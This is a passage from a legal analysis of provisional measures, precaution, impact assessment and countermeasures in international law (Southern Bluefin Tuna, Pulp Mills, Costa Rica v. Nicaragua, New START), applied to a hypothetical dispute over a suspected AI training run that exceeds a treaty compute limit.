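These measures were milder than those Australia and New Zealand had requested. The limits bound all three states, and the judges did not make Japan stop its 1999 programme, which it had promised to end by 31 August. Japan had argued that an interruption would spoil the data, and Laing treats this as an example of the Tribunal weighing the convenience of all the parties. The judges also told the three states to resume negotiations, which Japan had asked for in a counter-request.

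### Why the judges thought it urgent

The weakest part of the order is its treatment of urgency. Judge Vukas pointed out in his dissent (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Vukas*, 1999) that the experiment would end four days after the ruling, so an immediate stop would have saved only about a hundred tonnes of tuna. The arbitral tribunal would be in place before the end of the year and could deal with later programmes itself. He also doubted that the applicants believed their own warnings, since neither had offered to reduce its regular catch.

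Treves (1999), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Treves*, supported the order but conceded much of this. He thought the stock was unlikely to collapse before the arbitrators could act, but found urgency in "the stopping of a trend towards such collapse". The stock had been deteriorating for years, and he counted each further step as serious harm because the steps added up. An applicant could therefore establish urgency by showing a continuing decline, without proving that the stock would collapse in the meantime.

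Scientists also disagreed about whether the stock had recently begun to recover. If it had, there was no decline to stop. Treves answered that judges should resolve such doubts with caution when they assess urgency, and he admitted that only this approach made the tuna case urgent. He did not think the Tribunal first had to decide whether precaution was a rule of customary law, a question that matters more in the environmental cases on burden of proof. He considered caution part of the nature of provisional measures because they exist to keep the facts from changing before the final decision. He noted that the Italian, Spanish and Portuguese names for such measures refer to caution.

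The order itself calls on the three states to act with "prudence and caution" in future. Treves regretted that it does not apply the same caution to the judges' own assessment of urgency. It also does not mention a precautionary principle, although the applicants had relied on one. A later study, *Precautionary Principle/Approach and the United Nations Convention*, reads the order as a broad hint that the Convention requires precaution.

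### Does the harm have to be irreparable?

The ICJ orders measures only where there is a risk of irreparable prejudice. Laing argued that ITLOS need not apply this "grave standard", because Article 290 does not mention it. The Convention's test is whether measures are appropriate, and elsewhere it describes the harm that matters as "serious" or "significant". He would let judges weigh factors such as the gravity of the threat, the special value of the right and the importance of the public interest at stake. He also agreed with Australia's counsel that only the harmful activity has to be imminent, and the harm itself may come much later.

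He set two limits. Where the science is contested, he preferred to base measures mainly on the parties' rights and to rely on the environmental ground with caution. He also stressed that the Tribunal had not expressly reversed the burden of proof, so Japan did not have to show that its experiment was safe. He thought the arbitrators should decide any such question at the merits stage.

His view of irreparable harm has prevailed only in part. When applicants rely on their own rights, ITLOS has since looked for a risk of irreparable prejudice, much as the ICJ does. It still applies the lower threshold of serious harm to the marine environment.

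### The arbitrators revoke the order

The arbitral tribunal disagreed on jurisdiction, holding by four votes to one on 4 August 2000 that it could not hear the case. The 1993 convention allowed a dispute to go to a court or to arbitration only if all parties to the dispute consented, and the arbitrators read this as excluding the compulsory procedures of the Law of the Sea Convention. They unanimously revoked the order. No court ever decided whether the experiment was lawful or had harmed the stock.

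Japan had by then spent more than eleven months under limits that rested on a claim no tribunal had jurisdiction to decide. It received no compensation, but its loss was modest because the order had only held it to a quota it had accepted. The arbitrators added that revoking the order did not entitle the parties to disregard the effects it had already had. The ICJ's March 2022 order against Russia later raised a similar jurisdictional problem.

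### Later cases: mostly cooperation

Applicants in three later disputes asked for a complete halt to an activity, and none of them obtained it.

| Case | Request | Main measure ordered | Days to ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Bluefin Tuna (1999) | End the experiment and cut Japan's catch | Catch limits for all three states | 28 |
| MOX Plant (2001) | Suspend the authorisation of a nuclear fuel plant | Consultations and exchange of information | 24 |
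| Land Reclamation (2003) | Suspend building works in a strait | Joint study by independent experts | 33 |
| Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire (2015) | Suspend all oil operations in a disputed area | No new drilling | 57 |

ITLOS's *Order in the MOX Plant Case* (2001) concerned a British plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, that would make new fuel from material in spent nuclear fuel. Ireland feared radioactive pollution and accidents at sea. The plant was due to start work within weeks, but the judges found no urgency that required suspending it. The arbitral tribunal was expected to be formed in early February 2002, two months later, and Britain had promised that the plant would lead to no additional shipments of radioactive material by sea before that summer.

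The judges again spoke of "prudence and caution", but this time they ordered the two states only to consult, share information about risks to the Irish Sea and devise measures against pollution where appropriate. In a joint declaration, seven of the judges called cooperation the most effective measure available and hoped that the talks would produce a shared understanding of the science (Caminos, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2001). The tribunal probably went further in the tuna case because Japan had agreed that the stock was in serious trouble, whereas Britain accepted no comparable decline in the Irish Sea.

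Judge Wolfrum (2001) wrote that "probability is sufficient" when an applicant fears the consequences of an event that has not yet happened. Showing that harm is probable still requires some evidence. If a serious allegation and scientific doubt were enough, any applicant could obtain an order by describing a frightening enough risk.

In *Land Reclamation*, Malaysia objected to Singapore's extension of its coastline in the Straits of Johor, the narrow waterway between them. Malaysia said Singapore had not properly assessed the effects on currents, erosion and marine life. On 8 October 2003 the Tribunal unanimously ordered the two states to set up a group of independent experts to study the effects within a year and propose remedies. It also directed Singapore, taking the experts' reports into account, not to build in ways that might irreparably prejudice Malaysia's rights or seriously harm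 the marine environment.

The arbitral tribunal was due to be complete the next day, but the judges held that they could still act because newly appointed arbitrators also need time before they can review an order. This weakens Judge Vukas's argument about timing. The study worked well. In 2005, after the experts had reported, the two states settled the case and Singapore agreed to reshape part of its new shoreline.

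*Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire* concerned a disputed maritime boundary. Ghana had licensed companies to drill for oil in the area, and Côte d'Ivoire wanted all operations there suspended. The states had agreed that a special chamber of ITLOS would decide the whole dispute, so the judges acted under Article 290(1) and no arbitral tribunal had to be formed. They applied the ICJ's plausibility test and found that Côte d'Ivoire's claim met it.

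The chamber found too little evidence of an imminent risk of serious harm to the marine environment, although it again urged prudence and caution. Its main measure, ordered on 25 April 2015, instead protected Côte d'Ivoire's rights by prohibiting new drilling. New wells would permanently alter a seabed that might turn out to be Ivorian, and money could not fully repair this. The chamber let existing work continue because a complete stop would have cost Ghana and its companies a great deal, and idle equipment could have deteriorated and polluted the sea.

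In its judgment of September 2017, the chamber drew the boundary close to the line Ghana had claimed. Ghana had refrained from drilling new wells for almost two and a half years in waters that were mostly its own, and the chamber did not award it compensation for the delay.

### The example: uncertain conduct and uncertain harm

State A cannot take its case to ITLOS, because a suspected training run in a data centre raises no question under the Law of the Sea Convention. It can cite the tuna order before the ICJ, but the ICJ cannot order measures on the wider grounds in Article 290. The AI treaty would need its own version of that article, with wording such as "serious harm to public safety", to provide those grounds. Even then, A would need B's consent to jurisdiction.

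Suppose the treaty contains such a clause. A is then uncertain whether the company is training a model at all and how dangerous the model would be.

The tuna case helps A show danger without having to prove that a model trained above 10^24 FLOP will cause a catastrophe. A could argue, following Judge Treves, that each further day of training adds to the risk. But the judges in the tuna case started from a decline in the tuna stock that every party accepted. B could reply that companies trained models above this limit before the treaty existed, without disaster. A's case would be stronger if the treaty recorded the parties' agreement that training above the limit is dangerous.

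The case does little to help A show that B is carrying out the activity. Japan admitted that it was fishing, Britain had authorised its plant, Singapore was building openly, and Ghana had licensed the drilling. The judges in all four cases had to estimate the effects of an activity that nobody denied, whereas B denies the activity itself. Judge Wolfrum's remark about probability does not help A here, since he was discussing the consequences of a plant whose opening Britain had announced.

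A could argue that the same caution should apply to hidden conduct, since B holds the logs and could easily settle the matter. But a party could then restrain a rival with a bare allegation, which is also the objection to a purely legal plausibility test. A court could reasonably accept precaution as grounds for an inquiry into the conduct, but require evidence that training is under way before ordering a halt.

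The four cases suggest three possible orders:

- **A cap**, as in the tuna case, would require both A and B to keep every training run below 10^24 FLOP, but A could not check compliance. The tuna quotas had the same weakness. In 2006, reviews for the fisheries commission found signs that Japanese fleets had caught far more than they reported, and Japan accepted a much lower quota.
- **A ban on new work**, as in *Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire*, would let B's company go on running existing models for its customers. The judges would have to word it carefully, because an exemption for all work already under way would also protect a training run that had already started.
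- **A joint expert study**, as in *Land Reclamation*, fits the example best, because the experts could examine the logs and establish what the chips are computing. B would have to tolerate some risk to trade secrets and customers' data.

The experts in *Land Reclamation* had a year to report. In that time the cluster could perform about 250 times the permitted total of computation, so experts would need to report within days for their study to be useful. The order itself would also come late. Australia and New Zealand obtained theirs 43 days after notifying Japan of the arbitration, and in that time the cluster would reach about thirty times the permitted total.

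## Burden of proof and prior risk assessment in environmental cases

The judges in the tuna case called for caution but did not decide whether Japan had to prove that its experiment was safe. In other environmental disputes, a state that fears damage from a neighbour's project often has to prove the danger even though the neighbour holds the data. Some lawyers argue that precaution should therefore reverse the burden of proof. The ICJ rejected that argument in 2010, but it held in the same judgment that a state must assess a risky project before going ahead. A claimant that cannot prove harm can often still show that the assessment is missing.

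### Principle 15 and the argument for reversal

The usual statement of precaution is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Under this principle, if an activity threatens serious or irreversible environmental damage, governments may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" to postpone cost-effective protective measures. The Declaration is not binding, but many treaties contain similar clauses. Wollensak, in *The Precautionary Principle/Approach and the United Nations Convention*, derives three elements from these texts: a threat of environmental harm, scientific uncertainty, and action despite the uncertainty.

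Principle 15 removes one excuse for delay, so a government that wants to ban a suspect pesticide need not wait until scientists agree that it is dangerous. The principle does not mention the burden of proof. Lawyers disagree about whether the manufacturer must then prove the pesticide safe, partly because precaution has no universal definition. Wollensak notes that some versions merely permit a state to act, while others affect the burden or the standard of proof. Ambrus (2012), in *The Precautionary Principle and a Fair Allocation of the Burden of Proof*, likewise describes a "shift" in the burden as one interpretation among several.

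Supporters of reversing the burden of proof point out that the state running the project usually has the measurements and the engineers, so it can investigate the risk far more easily than its neighbour. A mistaken ruling in that state's favour may also cause permanent harm, because money cannot bring back a lost species. The main objection is that nobody can prove an activity carries no risk. If doubt alone shifted the burden, a neighbour could delay almost any dam or factory by naming a danger that scientists cannot rule out. A compromise would shift the burden only after the claimant had produced some evidence of danger.

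### New Zealand's request of 1995

New Zealand first sued France in 1973 over atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. The ICJ ended the case in 1974 because France had promised to stop those tests. Paragraph 63 of the judgment allowed New Zealand to return to the Court if the "basis" of the judgment were affected. France had meanwhile withdrawn its consent to the Court's jurisdiction, so New Zealand could return only under that paragraph.

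In 1995 France announced a new series of tests, this time underground, at the atolls of Mururoa and Fangataufa. New Zealand returned to the Court on 21 August. It argued that the precautionary principle required France to show in advance that the tests would not contaminate the sea, and that testing without an environmental impact assessment (a study of a project's likely effects, done before it starts) was unlawful.

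The judges did not rule on these arguments. They held that the 1974 judgment concerned only atmospheric tests, so underground tests could not affect its basis. The United Nations' *Request for an Examination of the Situation* (1995) records that the Court dismissed the request on 22 September, along with New Zealand's request for provisional measures and five other states' attempts to join the case. Kelly reported in The Independent that the vote was twelve to three.

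Weeramantry (1995), one of the dissenters, did address the question of proof in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry*, starting from the fact that France held the information and New Zealand had only secondary sources. According to New Zealand, France had allowed three limited scientific investigations at Mururoa and none at Fangataufa, where the larger explosions had taken place. One team, led by the oceanographer Jacques Cousteau, had concluded that radioactive material could leak within 100 to 300 years, much sooner than previously estimated. France replied that the tests were safe and that the level of radioactivity at Mururoa was less than a third of New Zealand's.

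Weeramantry thought environmental law had developed the precautionary principle to deal with this imbalance. He called a reversed burden "sufficiently well established" for the Court to apply, but he left the burden on New Zealand. He asked only for a prima facie case of danger and found that New Zealand had made one. His opinion is weak authority for reversal because it is a dissent and the point did not affect his conclusion.

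He was more influential on impact assessment, which he treated as ancillary to precaution. He accepted that New Zealand's fears might prove groundless, but thought nobody could know this before an assessment. France asked the International Atomic Energy Agency to study the two atolls, and in 1998, two years after the last test, the scientists reported that they expected the remaining radioactivity to have no effects on health. New Zealand had wanted that kind of evidence before the tests.

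### Pulp Mills: the burden stays where it was

The ICJ answered the question about the burden fifteen years later in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), its final judgment on the mills that Argentina had failed to stop by provisional measures. Only one of the two mills went into operation, in November 2007. Argentina argued that the precautionary approach of the 1975 treaty governing the shared river required Uruguay to prove the mill harmless, or at least placed an equal burden on both sides. Uruguay answered that precaution could not reverse the burden unless the treaty expressly provided for this.

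The judges accepted that precaution might be relevant to interpreting and applying the treaty, but held that it did not reverse the ordinary burden of proof. They also said that a respondent should cooperate by providing any evidence it held that could help the Court. This partly addresses the problem of one party having more information than the other, but the judges attached no penalty to a refusal.

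Argentina then lost its pollution claims because it could not prove them. It pointed to an algal bloom, malformed microscopic animals, dioxin in fish and clams that had lost fat. The Court found no clear relationship between the mill's discharges and the changes in the animals, and rejected the claims about harm by eleven votes to three. Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma dissented jointly because they thought the Court should have consulted independent experts instead of weighing the parties' conflicting technical reports itself.

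The Court did recognise a duty that arises before any harm. It observed that states had accepted impact assessment so widely that general international law could now be said to require it for industrial projects that may have a significant adverse effect across a border. The state must carry out the assessment before the project begins and monitor the effects once operations have started.

This duty is part of due diligence, the obligation to make a proper effort to prevent harm. A state that makes this effort does not breach the obligation merely because harm occurs. In the river case, due diligence included supervising private operators as well as public ones, so Uruguay could not have defended itself by saying that a company owned the mill.

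The Court left each state to decide what an assessment must contain, taking into account the project's size and likely impact. This makes an existing assessment difficult to challenge. Argentina objected that nobody had properly considered other sites for the mill, but the judges answered that the company had evaluated four sites before choosing one.

Uruguay had nevertheless broken the treaty's procedural rules by failing to inform the joint river commission and notify Argentina in time, and by letting construction begin while the two states were still negotiating. Argentina wanted the mill dismantled. The judges refused because Uruguay had been free to build, at its own risk, once the negotiating period ended in February 2006, and because Argentina had not proved any pollution. They also refused compensation because they considered a declaration of the procedural breach sufficient.

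### The duty in steps: Costa Rica and Nicaragua

*Pulp Mills* did not explain how a state should determine whether a project is risky enough to need an assessment. The International Court of Justice (2015) addressed this question in two joined cases about the San Juan River, which runs along part of the border between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. Nicaragua had dredged the river, and Costa Rica had built a road beside it. Each accused the other of starting work without a proper assessment.

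The judges applied the duty to all kinds of activity, not only industrial ones, and divided it into three steps.

| Step | Nicaragua's dredging | Costa Rica's road |
|---|---|---|
| Before starting, find out whether there is a risk of significant harm to the other state | A 2006 study found no significant effect on the flow of Costa Rica's Colorado River | Costa Rica claimed to have checked, but offered no evidence |
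| If there is such a risk, carry out an impact assessment | No duty, because there was no such risk | Breach |
| If the assessment confirms the risk, notify and consult the other state where this is needed to decide on protective measures | No duty | The Court did not examine this, since there was no assessment |

The road was nearly 160 kilometres long and followed the river for 108 of them. About half the riverside stretch lay within 100 metres of the bank, and some of it within five metres. Much of it crossed slopes or land that had been forest, so rain and storms could wash soil into the river. Protected wetlands lay nearby. The judges assessed the project as it stood when building began at the end of 2010 and concluded that it carried a risk of significant harm.

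Costa Rica had also pleaded an emergency. Nicaraguan troops had occupied a disputed piece of land near the river's mouth, and Costa Rica said it needed the road to reach police posts and evacuate people. The judges found that this emergency did not excuse Costa Rica from assessing the project, because the road would take years to finish, reached only part of the area, and was begun before the government declared the emergency. They did not decide whether an emergency can ever excuse a state from making an assessment.

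The three studies Costa Rica produced from 2012 to 2015 came too late, because they measured damage from stretches of road already built. An assessment has to evaluate the risk of harm in advance, while the builder can still change the design.

### Why no harm is needed

Nicaragua lost the other half of its claim, for which it had to prove that the road had caused significant harm. It relied largely on models and estimates. The judges found that the road had increased the river's sediment by at most 2%, and that Nicaragua had not proved significant damage to the riverbed, shipping, fish or water quality. They still held unanimously that Costa Rica had broken its duty to assess the road's impact.

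The two findings are consistent because the duties apply at different times. A state breaks the duty to assess when it begins a risky project without an assessment, even if the project later turns out to cause no harm.

The claimant still has to show that the project was risky. Costa Rica's complaint about the dredging failed because it did not show this. Once a claimant has shown the risk, the respondent must in practice produce the assessment. Costa Rica said it had made a preliminary check, but lost the point because it offered no evidence of one. Nicaragua did not have to prove that no such record existed. This gives claimants part of what New Zealand wanted in 1995 without formally changing the burden of proof.

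As in *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice declared the breach and considered the declaration a sufficient remedy. It refused to award compensation or order Costa Rica to restore the land because Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. It also saw no need to order assessments of later roadworks, although it confirmed that Costa Rica must carry them out where there is a risk of such harm.

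### Three advisory opinions

Since *Pulp Mills*, judges have developed precaution mainly as part of due diligence, in three advisory opinions. These opinions answer legal questions from international bodies and do not bind states, but courts and governments treat them as weighty statements of the law.

A company that wants to mine the deep seabed needs a state to sponsor it. In February 2011, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of ITLOS answered a question from the International Seabed Authority about what a sponsoring state must do. The Chamber held that the state must use its best efforts to make the company comply, and that riskier activities call for greater diligence. It also held that precaution is an integral part of this duty, so a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks" when the scientific evidence is insufficient. The Chamber saw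 a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, but did not say that the process was complete.

In May 2024 the full Tribunal answered a request from a group of small island states about climate change. It treated greenhouse gas emissions as pollution of the sea and called the required diligence "stringent" because the risk of serious and irreversible harm is high. It also held that states must apply the precautionary approach when the science is uncertain. The Law of the Sea Convention does not mention precaution, but the judges found it implicit in the definition of pollution, which covers substances likely to cause harm as well as those that already have. They also required assessments to include cumulative effects, which is important when each project adds only a little to the total.

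The ICJ gave its own climate opinion in July 2025, which the American Society of International Law counts as only the Court's fifth unanimous advisory opinion. The Court included precaution and impact assessment in the due diligence required by the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm. Foster, a law professor at Auckland, reads the Court as unequivocal that precaution applies where the science is uncertain. She adds that how much care a state must take depends on both the probability and the seriousness of the possible harm. A low probability therefore does not excuse inaction if the harm would be grave enough.

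Between 2011 and 2025, the judges made it harder for a state to justify doing nothing. They did not require a state to prove its activity safe in any of the three opinions, and a claimant before the ICJ still has to prove its case, as Argentina had to.

### The example: asking for the assessment

State A cannot prove that the company in State B is training a model above 10^24 FLOP. If B had a duty to assess the risk, A may find it easier to prove that B never did so.

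General international law gives A an uncertain basis for such a duty. The cases concern harm to another state's environment, and the International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles on preventing cross-border harm cover only harm caused through an activity's physical consequences. An impact assessment of the data centre would normally cover its use of power and water. A court would have to extend the rule considerably to require B to assess what a trained model might do in other countries.

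The treaty's duty to prevent prohibited training is a more obvious basis, and it requires some vigilance over private companies. If A sends B its imagery, shipping records and the defector's account, B can hardly claim it had no warning. But in *Bosnia v. Serbia* the ICJ held that a state breaks the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. If the judges read the AI treaty the same way, A would again have to prove that the training run took place.

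A separate assessment clause would avoid the problem if it applied to data centres above a certain size. The treaty could require each party to assess any data centre with more than 10,000 H100-class chips before it opens, and to give the assessment to other parties on request. A could then rely on its shipping records for 20,000 chips. B's explanation that the chips run existing models for customers would also help A, because it would confirm that the chips are there and in use. A clause that applied only to training runs would be of little use, since B denies that there is one.

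A would next ask for the assessment. If B withheld it, A could sue over the refusal alone, and B would have to show the judges a document to avoid a finding that it had made no assessment. A study written after the centre opened would not cure the breach. This charge is also less serious than secretly endangering the world, so the judges would have less reason to demand an exceptional degree of certainty.

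The breach would be complete when the centre opened, so A would not have to wait 35 hours for the training run to pass the limit. The judgment would still come late. The ICJ took almost four years to decide each of *Pulp Mills* and the Costa Rican road case, and in that time the cluster could perform about 1,000 times the permitted total.

A would then probably win a declaration that B had broken the treaty. But unless A also proved a prohibited run, it could not expect the Court to order the model deleted or the centre closed, just as Argentina could not have the mill dismantled. B would still have to assess any later expansion that the clause covered. B could also avoid most of these consequences by producing a thin assessment at the outset, so the treaty would need to specify what an assessment must contain, such as the planned uses of the chips and the logs that the operator must keep.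 The drafters could also expressly require the operator to prove that no prohibited training is taking place, since *Pulp Mills* does not prevent states from agreeing to reverse the burden of proof.

If A's suspicion were wrong, this route would do little damage. B would pay for a study it had promised to make, and might have to disclose some commercial information. If B produced a sound assessment, A would lose only its legal costs. If B had never joined the treaty, A would have to rely on the general rule, which is uncertain. If no court had jurisdiction, A could still ask for the assessment, and a refusal would strengthen its suspicion, but no judge would rule on the breach.

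Precaution would not entitle A to enter the data centre, disable its chips or hack it to copy its logs. Under Principle 15, scientific doubt is not a reason to delay measures that a state may otherwise take, but the principle gives no state new powers on another's territory. In the river cases, the duty to assess fell on the state carrying out the project, not on its neighbour. The trade rule that lets a state restrict imports on health grounds while the science is unsettled likewise applies at that state's own border.

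Precaution also does not excuse a breach of A's own obligations. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, Hungary stopped work that a treaty required on a dam project because it feared ecological damage, and it had to plead necessity. A could stop selling chips to B on precautionary grounds if it had never promised to supply them, but otherwise it would need a separate legal justification.

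## Urgent countermeasures and the risk of acting in error

If State B has breached an obligation it owes State A, A may take a countermeasure by withholding something it owes B until B complies. The countermeasure can excuse A for breaking its own obligation, which precaution does not do. A does not need a court's permission and can often act within a day. The excuse holds only if B actually committed the breach, so A bears the risk of being wrong.

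The International Law Commission (ILC) set out the conditions for countermeasures in Articles 49 to 54 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as customary law. In its commentary, *Countermeasures*, the ILC attributes countermeasures to a system that does not yet guarantee an injured state an impartial court. It adds that states can abuse them, especially when one is much stronger than the other.

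### The conditions

Under Article 49, a state may take countermeasures only against the state responsible for an earlier breach, and only to make that state stop the breach and repair the damage, not to punish it. The measures must be temporary, and under Article 53 they must end once the responsible state has complied. A state that can choose between several lawful and effective measures should choose one that lets it resume its obligations later.

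Article 50 bars countermeasures that use force or violate fundamental human rights or the most basic rules of international law. It also protects embassies, diplomats and their documents, so A could not search B's embassy for papers about the data centre. The ban on force includes threats. In 2000 Surinamese patrol boats ordered an oil rig licensed by Guyana out of disputed waters. Suriname later defended this as a countermeasure, but the arbitrators in *Guyana v. Suriname* (2007) found that the order was a threat of force and rejected the defence.

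Article 51 of the Articles on State Responsibility requires a countermeasure to be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake. The state need not respond in kind, although a response in the same field is easier to defend as proportionate. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), Czechoslovakia responded to Hungary's unjustified withdrawal from the dam project by diverting most of the Danube onto its own territory. The ICJ held that the diversion was disproportionate, and therefore unlawful despite Hungary's breach, because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common river.

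Article 52 also requires the injured state, before it takes countermeasures, to demand that the other state comply, notify it of the decision to take them, and offer to negotiate. The demand can be informal. In a 2024 paper for Chatham House, a London research institute, Dias writes that even a general condemnation may be enough if it covers the breach.

### What urgency removes

Article 52(2) of the ILC's Articles on State Responsibility lets an injured state take "such urgent countermeasures as are necessary to preserve its rights" without first giving notice of them or offering to negotiate. The ILC had in mind a wrongdoing state that could empty its bank accounts in the injured state as soon as it learned of a planned freeze. The ILC's main examples are temporary asset freezes and stay orders.

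| Requirement | Ordinary countermeasure | Urgent countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| A real earlier breach | Yes | Yes |
| Demand to comply | Yes | Yes |
| Prior notice of the decision | Yes | No |
| Prior offer to negotiate | Yes | No |
| Proportionality, reversibility where possible, no force | Yes | Yes |

According to Dias, the United States, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Italy and Costa Rica appear to accept that, in exceptional cases, a state responding to a cyber operation may skip the demand as well. She considers this exception unnecessary, since a state can make the demand and act immediately afterwards.

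Even in urgent cases, a state cannot take countermeasures until a breach has begun. Chen, Coco and colleagues, two European and two Chinese lawyers, agree in *Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (2024) that countermeasures cannot justify action against a future breach, even an imminent one. Dias allows for one borderline case, in which a state carries out a series of closely connected cyberattacks. The victim may then be able to treat the next attack as part of a breach that has already begun.

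### Acting at one's peril

In its commentary on Article 49, the ILC warns that a state taking countermeasures "acts at its peril" if its view of the breach proves wrong. The test is objective, so the other state must actually have broken the law, whatever the acting state believed. If there was no breach, the countermeasure is itself a breach, and the state that took it owes reparation.

The arbitrators in *Naulilaa* (1928) dealt with a mistake of this kind. In October 1914, while Portugal was still neutral in the First World War, Portuguese soldiers at a fort in Angola killed three Germans after a series of misunderstandings. German troops attacked Portuguese posts in reprisal. The arbitrators held that Portugal had not broken international law, so Germany had nothing to retaliate for. They also faulted Germany for making no prior demand and for using excessive force. (Today the attack would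 be unlawful whatever Portugal had done.)

One argument for excusing a state that makes a reasonable mistake is that often no court has jurisdiction and the suspected state holds the evidence. A strict rule then discourages careful governments from acting and favours the states that hide their breaches best. Finland has pointed out that the victim of a cyber operation may be able to identify the responsible state only afterwards, although it should normally take countermeasures while the wrongful act is still going on. Supporters of an excuse can also quote the arbitrators in the *Air Service* case of 1978, who said that "each State establishes for itself its legal situation vis-à-vis other States".

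The ILC answers that this remark does not go that far. The United States was responding to an actual breach by France, so the arbitrators never held that a mistaken belief would have been enough. Another objection is that excusing A because of its belief would be unfair to an innocent B, which would have to bear the loss. B might then reasonably believe that A had acted unlawfully and respond in turn, and each state would have an excuse for harming the other. Chen and colleagues agree that good faith is not enough, and the Chinese authors add that relying on a state's own confidence leaves too much room for abuse.

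The strict view is clearly the prevailing one. Good faith may still matter when a court decides the consequences, since Dias notes suggestions that it could mitigate the acting state's responsibility. No settled rule determines by how much. (A mistaken use of force raises the same problem with much more at stake.)

A state's countermeasures defence may also fail because the tribunal cannot decide whether the other state committed a breach first. In *Corn Products International v. Mexico* (2008), an American company challenged Mexico's tax on soft drinks sweetened with corn syrup before an investment tribunal. Mexico argued that the tax was a response to earlier breaches of the North American trade agreement by the United States. The United States was not a party to the case, so the arbitrators had no jurisdiction to decide whether it had committed those breaches. They refused to waive the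 requirement of a prior breach, and Mexico's defence failed. They also held that the company had rights of its own under the agreement, which a countermeasure against its government could not take away.

The objective test can also help a state, because if the breach was real, thin evidence at the time does not by itself make the response unlawful. International law does not prescribe what evidence a state must have before it takes countermeasures, nor does it require the state to publish that evidence. A state can therefore act before it has proof, but it may need proof later, because it would normally bear the burden of proving its excuse in court.

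### Acting while a dispute is pending

IILJ's *Air Services Agreement Case* (2016), a summary from an institute at New York University, describes the dispute behind the *Air Service* arbitration. Under agreements of 1946 and 1960, US airlines could fly from the west coast to Paris through London. In 1978 Pan American announced that its passengers would change to a smaller aircraft in London. France objected that the 1946 agreement did not allow this and refused to accept the service. The United States then ordered the suspension of Air France's flights to Los Angeles.

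The arbitrators found that France had broken the agreement and that the American response was lawful. France argued that the two losses did not match, but the arbitrators considered both the airlines' revenue and the importance of the principle to the United States, which had similar aviation agreements with many other countries. They called their assessment "very approximative", and one arbitrator, Paul Reuter, had serious doubts that the response was proportionate.

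They also rejected the idea that a state must wait for negotiations to fail before taking countermeasures. A state may take them during talks if it makes a genuine effort to settle the dispute. It has less freedom to do so once a tribunal that can protect both sides is in place, because provisional measures can then serve the same purpose.

The ILC based Article 52(3) on this reasoning. A state must suspend its countermeasures if the wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is before a court that can bind both parties. Because both conditions must be met, filing a case does not by itself require a state to suspend countermeasures against a continuing breach. An arbitral tribunal whose arbitrators have not been appointed does not count as a court for this purpose. Under Article 52(4), the state may take countermeasures again if the other state fails to take part in the proceedings in good faith,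 for example by ignoring an order for provisional measures.

Lawyers disagree about whether a state should try other means of settlement before taking countermeasures. In Chen and colleagues, the Chinese contributors would require at least an attempt, even in an emergency, because a state can always propose talks. The European contributors follow the ILC, which requires only an offer to negotiate and waives that requirement in urgent cases.

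### Withholding the New START data

The United States used countermeasures under an arms control treaty in 2023. New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each and required them to exchange data and admit inspectors. In February 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending the treaty. The U.S. State Department's fact sheet of 1 June, *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023), called the suspension legally invalid. In the U.S. government's view, Russia was still bound by the treaty and therefore in breach of it.

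The United States had already stopped the twice-yearly data exchange in March. The news agency report *US* (APA, 2023) gives the American explanation that Russia had first failed to share its own data. From 1 June the United States also withheld daily notifications on the status and location of its weapons and telemetry (flight data) from missile tests, and refused inspections on its territory. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*, the United States continued to respect the central limits on its arsenal and to announce missile launches under separate agreements.

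The United States followed the ILC's conditions closely. Its officials held talks with Russia the week before, and The Washington Times (2023) reported that they notified Moscow in advance. The measures mirrored Russia's conduct, which made them easy to defend as proportionate. Washington also said it would reverse them if Russia complied.

The US countermeasures were only partly reversible. The United States could resume its notifications at any time, but a notification about where a missile was last month is of little use. The ILC uses almost the same example to explain why a countermeasure need be reversible only "as far as possible". The measures also failed, since Russia had not resumed inspections when New START expired in February 2026.

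This is a useful precedent for choosing a moderate response, but a weak one for acting on suspicion. Russia had openly announced that it would stop performing the treaty, so the two governments disagreed about the law rather than the facts. Separate rules govern a state's power to suspend a treaty after a material breach, because a countermeasure leaves the treaty in force.

### Who may act?

Only an injured state has a clear right to take countermeasures. Under Article 42, a state is injured if the breached obligation was owed to it individually. It is also injured if the obligation was shared and the breach specially affected it, such as when pollution from the high seas reaches a coastal state's beaches.

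Article 42(b)(ii) goes further for treaties under which each party's performance depends on everyone else's. The main example in the ILC's commentary, reprinted in the United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012), is a disarmament treaty. If one party secretly rearms, restraint becomes dangerous for every other party, so each of them counts as injured even if it has suffered no measurable damage.

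The ILC wanted to keep this category narrow. The breach must radically affect the rights or the performance of all the other parties, and a minor violation of a disarmament treaty might not do so.

A state may have a legal interest in a breach that did not injure it. The Gambia had such an interest when it sued Myanmar over genocide, but it is less clear whether a state in this position may also take countermeasures. Article 54 preserves its right to take "lawful measures", a phrase the ILC chose because it could not agree that such measures included countermeasures.

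Governments had taken such action before. The United States and several European countries suspended the landing rights of Poland's national airline after the Polish government imposed martial law in 1981. In 1998 Britain banned Yugoslav flights without giving the year's notice that its aviation treaty required. Britain argued that President Milosevic's government had forfeited its right to that notice "on moral and political grounds" because of his human rights record. The ILC found the practice too sparse and too concentrated among a few states to establish a rule.

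Since then more states have taken positions, mostly about cyber operations. Chen and colleagues examined 33 national statements and found that only ten discussed whether an uninjured state may take countermeasures. Austria, Costa Rica, Ireland and Poland would allow an uninjured state to take them in the general interest. Estonia, Costa Rica and Ireland would allow it to take them at the injured state's request, which France and Canada oppose. Chen and colleagues conclude that it is safer to assume that neither kind is lawful yet.

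### Unfriendly acts that need no excuse

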